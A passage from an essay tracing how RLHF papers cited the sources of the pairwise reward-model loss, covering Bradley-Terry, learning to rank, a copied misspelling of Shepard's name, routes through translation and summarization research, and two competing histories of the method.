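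Papers never stopped naming Bradley and Terry, although several influential language-model papers left them out. In the table, the 2017 and 2018 papers name them, and in May 2023 Rafailov's team already called the Bradley-Terry model "a popular choice". Outside these eight papers, the 2022 work on reward learning with decision trees used the name, and so did Zhu, Jordan and Jiao in their proofs early in 2023. After 2023, Sun's team put it in a title, and by 2026 Liu, Shi and Sun could present reward modelling to statisticians as a problem of paired comparisons.

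Eight papers are too few to date a change in the whole field, and they are not independent. All but the one by Rafailov's team at Stanford come from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, where members of the 2017 team worked. They show what one line of researchers cited, though it is the most influential line.

The share of papers using this loss that cite Bradley and Terry each year would be a better measure of citing habits than the 1952 paper's yearly citation counts. Statisticians, ecologists and sports analysts also cite that paper, and the number of RLHF papers has grown so quickly that the count would have risen even if citing habits had stayed the same. Somebody would have to find the papers that use the loss by searching for its formula, since a search for "Bradley-Terry" would miss those that don't mention the name.

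A paper's purpose may explain its citations better than its date does. Ziegler's and Askell's teams used the loss as a step in training, so citing the last team that had used it was enough. Rafailov's team needed an explicit assumption about how people choose for its derivation, and Zhu's team needed one for its proofs. A named model is a convenient way to state such an assumption. Ibarz's team is an exception because it didn't need the assumption but still mentioned Bradley–Terry and Elo, in sentences that are close to those in the 2017 paper and probably came from there.

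### Learning to rank, three years late

The most informative citation is in Stiennon and colleagues' discussion of related work, where they write that their reward modelling approach "was developed in prior work on learning to rank". They cite Tie-Yan Liu's 2011 textbook on learning to rank, two papers on search from 1989 and 1994, and Joachims's work on clicks from 2002 and 2005. Christiano, who led this project, and Amodei, who was also on the team, were two of the six people who had cited nothing from learning to rank in 2017.

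The sentence could mean that the team learned the approach from the ranking literature, or only that ranking researchers developed it first. The second meaning would fit a team that noticed the resemblance later, perhaps because a new member or a reader of a draft pointed it out. A year earlier, Ziegler's team, which also included Christiano and Amodei, had said nothing about ranking and had described its method as following the 2017 paper. If learning to rank had been the known source all along, that description would have been a natural place to mention it.

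Even so, this is the closest any of the 2017 authors have come in print to saying where training a scorer on pairs began. For the 2020 reward model, it counts as documented borrowing because it comes from the model's own authors. For the 2017 model, it is later testimony from two of its six authors. It is consistent with the explanation that such scorers were common knowledge by then, and with the link through Akrour's group, which had taken its ranking method from Joachims. It is less helpful about the loss itself, because learning to rank includes several losses and the papers by Joachims use a different one. Stiennon's team doesn't cite the RankNet paper.

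The same team also cited outside evidence for asking people to compare, which the 2017 team had not done. In a footnote, it supported its choice of comparisons over ratings with a 2019 paper by Margaret Li, Jason Weston and Stephen Roller on evaluating chatbots. The reference list contains one classic of psychology, Likert's 1932 article on his rating scale. The team used such a scale to evaluate finished summaries, but had decided against ratings for training.

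### Following a misspelling

Copied mistakes in citations can reveal whether people read the papers they cite. Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury looked for such mistakes in *Read before you cite!* (2003), a study of about 4,300 citations of a well-known physics paper. They found misprints in 196 of the citations, but only 45 different misprints, the most common of which occurred 78 times. Dozens of people are very unlikely to have made the same mistake in a string of digits independently, so most of them must have copied the reference from somebody else's list. If each different misprint came from one person who had looked at the original, and the repetitions came from copying, then roughly 45 / 196, or 23 per cent, of the people who cited the paper had consulted it.

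"Luce-Shephard", the misspelling in the 2017 paper, can serve as the same kind of marker. Akrour's team had spelled Shepard's name correctly in 2014, so if Christiano's team took the joint name from there, they introduced the mistake. Ibarz's team left out Luce and Shepard, so the mistake disappeared from this line of papers after one year. None of the six later papers in the table mentions the Luce–Shepard rule where it gives the loss. Sun's team repeated the misspelling in 2024 and cited the 2017 paper for it, so the misspelling only confirms what the citation already shows.

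Two cases are weak evidence of copying, and this misspelling is a less reliable sign than a misprinted page number. Shephard is a common spelling of the surname, so two people could easily make the mistake independently. A careful author would also correct it without comment, which would hide the copying. However, the mistake is in the running text, which people write themselves. Reference lists now often come from databases, so a shared mistake there may mean only that two teams used the same database. Stiennon's list, for example, dates Joachims's eye-tracking paper to 2005 but gives the volume of a periodical that reprinted it in 2017. Someone copying from the original would be unlikely to produce that combination.

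In its reference list, Ziegler's team gives the 2017 paper's pages as 4302 to 4310, while Stiennon's team and the InstructGPT team give 4299 to 4307. Both ranges are in circulation, so neither is necessarily a mistake. The difference suggests that Stiennon's team did not simply reuse Ziegler's bibliography, although several people worked on both projects. The InstructGPT team may have reused Stiennon's, or both teams may have used the same database.

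Ziegler's team left the minus sign out of its printed loss. Without it, the example with four texts has a loss of −0.744, and minimizing the loss would train the reward model to give the chosen text a lower probability. The team's results show that its program did not contain this error. Stiennon's team printed the minus sign, so it either rewrote the equation or noticed the mistake.

(Ziegler's team did once train with a reversed sign. A programming change accidentally flipped both the reward and the penalty for straying from the starting model. The model went on writing fluent English but tried to earn the lowest possible score, and since labellers had instructions to mark sexually explicit text very low, it wrote nothing else. The team was asleep at the time.)

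### The route through translation and summarization

While OpenAI and DeepMind were working on games, researchers in language processing had begun to train systems on human judgements of text. Julia Kreutzer, Stefan Riezler and colleagues did so for machine translation in 2018. That year, Yang Gao, Christian Meyer and Iryna Gurevych published a method that learned to summarize from a user's preferences. They called it APRIL, the name Akrour's group had given its robot method in 2012. Both names abbreviate a phrase about active preferences and reinforcement learning, so the match is little evidence of a connection. In 2019, the three worked with Florian Böhm and others to train a reward function for news summaries and then a system to maximize it, which is the RLHF approach applied to text.

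Ziegler and colleagues knew this research. They cite Kreutzer's work as reward learning for translation, and describe a later version of Gao's method as a summarization tool that learns a reward for one article at a time. They call Böhm's paper concurrent with their own, implying that they worked independently, which is believable because the two papers appeared within weeks of each other. They say Böhm's paper examines the learned reward on news summaries in more detail, while theirs covers more tasks and uses larger models.

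Böhm's work had a more direct influence a year later, in 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were following both Böhm's team and Ziegler's. This connected the language-processing route to the one from robots and games, though it is less clear what Böhm's work contributed. Stiennon's team calls its method most similar to Ziegler's and describes Böhm's data as ratings of about 2,500 summaries, so the practice of asking for comparisons came from elsewhere. Böhm's team had shown that people preferred summaries from a system trained on a learned reward to those from one trained on ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon's team made the same argument against ROUGE with much larger models.

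Ziegler's and Stiennon's teams at OpenAI cite different 2018 papers by Kreutzer. Ziegler's cites one on how reliable human feedback is and how well a system can learn from it, while Stiennon's cites one on whether feedback from users can improve translation. The InstructGPT team cites the same paper as Stiennon's, and the page numbers in its reference list also match Stiennon's rather than Ziegler's. None of these teams cites Kreutzer, Gao or Böhm where it presents the loss.

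RLHF for language models also penalizes a model for moving too far from the original, and this penalty has a clearer origin in work on generating sequences. In 2017 Natasha Jaques and colleagues fine-tuned a network that composed melodies, using rules of music theory as the reward and a penalty of this kind. They later used the same kind of penalty for dialogue. Ziegler's team says that it follows Jaques's work on the penalty, and Stiennon's and Rafailov's teams also cite her for it. The penalty is separate from the reward model, but direct preference optimization depends on it because the penalty connects a reward to the probabilities of answers.

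### Two histories of the same method

The two best-known histories of RLHF both date from 2023. The one by Kaufmann's team starts from preference-based reinforcement learning, while the one by Lambert, Gilbert and Zick starts from philosophy and utility theory. The citations in the eight papers fit the Kaufmann history much better. Ibarz's team, like Christiano's, cites papers by Akrour's group, Wilson's group and others on learning from human ratings or rankings. No team in the table cites Bentham or the *Port-Royal Logic* where it presents the loss, and the full reference lists of Ziegler's and Stiennon's teams contain no work on utility theory.

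Lambert and colleagues, however, asked which assumptions RLHF makes about people, such as that a single number can represent what somebody wants, and where those assumptions had been defended or attacked before. Economists and philosophers have discussed these assumptions for centuries, and their discussion matters to anyone who uses a reward model, whether or not its programmer had read them.

Kaufmann's account has gaps for the later period. Ziegler's and Stiennon's teams cite neither Akrour nor Wilson, and in practice they treat Christiano's paper as the start of research on learning from preferences. Both teams also drew on ideas from language processing, and Stiennon's team credited work on web search. A history of preference-based reinforcement learning alone explains the 2017 system well but includes only some of the sources the language-model teams acknowledged. Rafailov and colleagues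 come closer in a sentence describing RLHF for language models as a convergence of research on training language models by reinforcement learning with research on learning from preferences.

Short historical remarks in technical papers are often less reliable than either account, especially about Bradley and Terry. Besides the sports teams that Sun's team mentions, there is a version in which Bradley and Terry made the model to rank chess players, which confuses them with Zermelo. The confusion is understandable, because people now use the model for sport and often mention Elo alongside them. But it makes the model look like a way to score contests with clear winners, whereas tasters can disagree about the same piece of pork, as people can about two chatbot answers.
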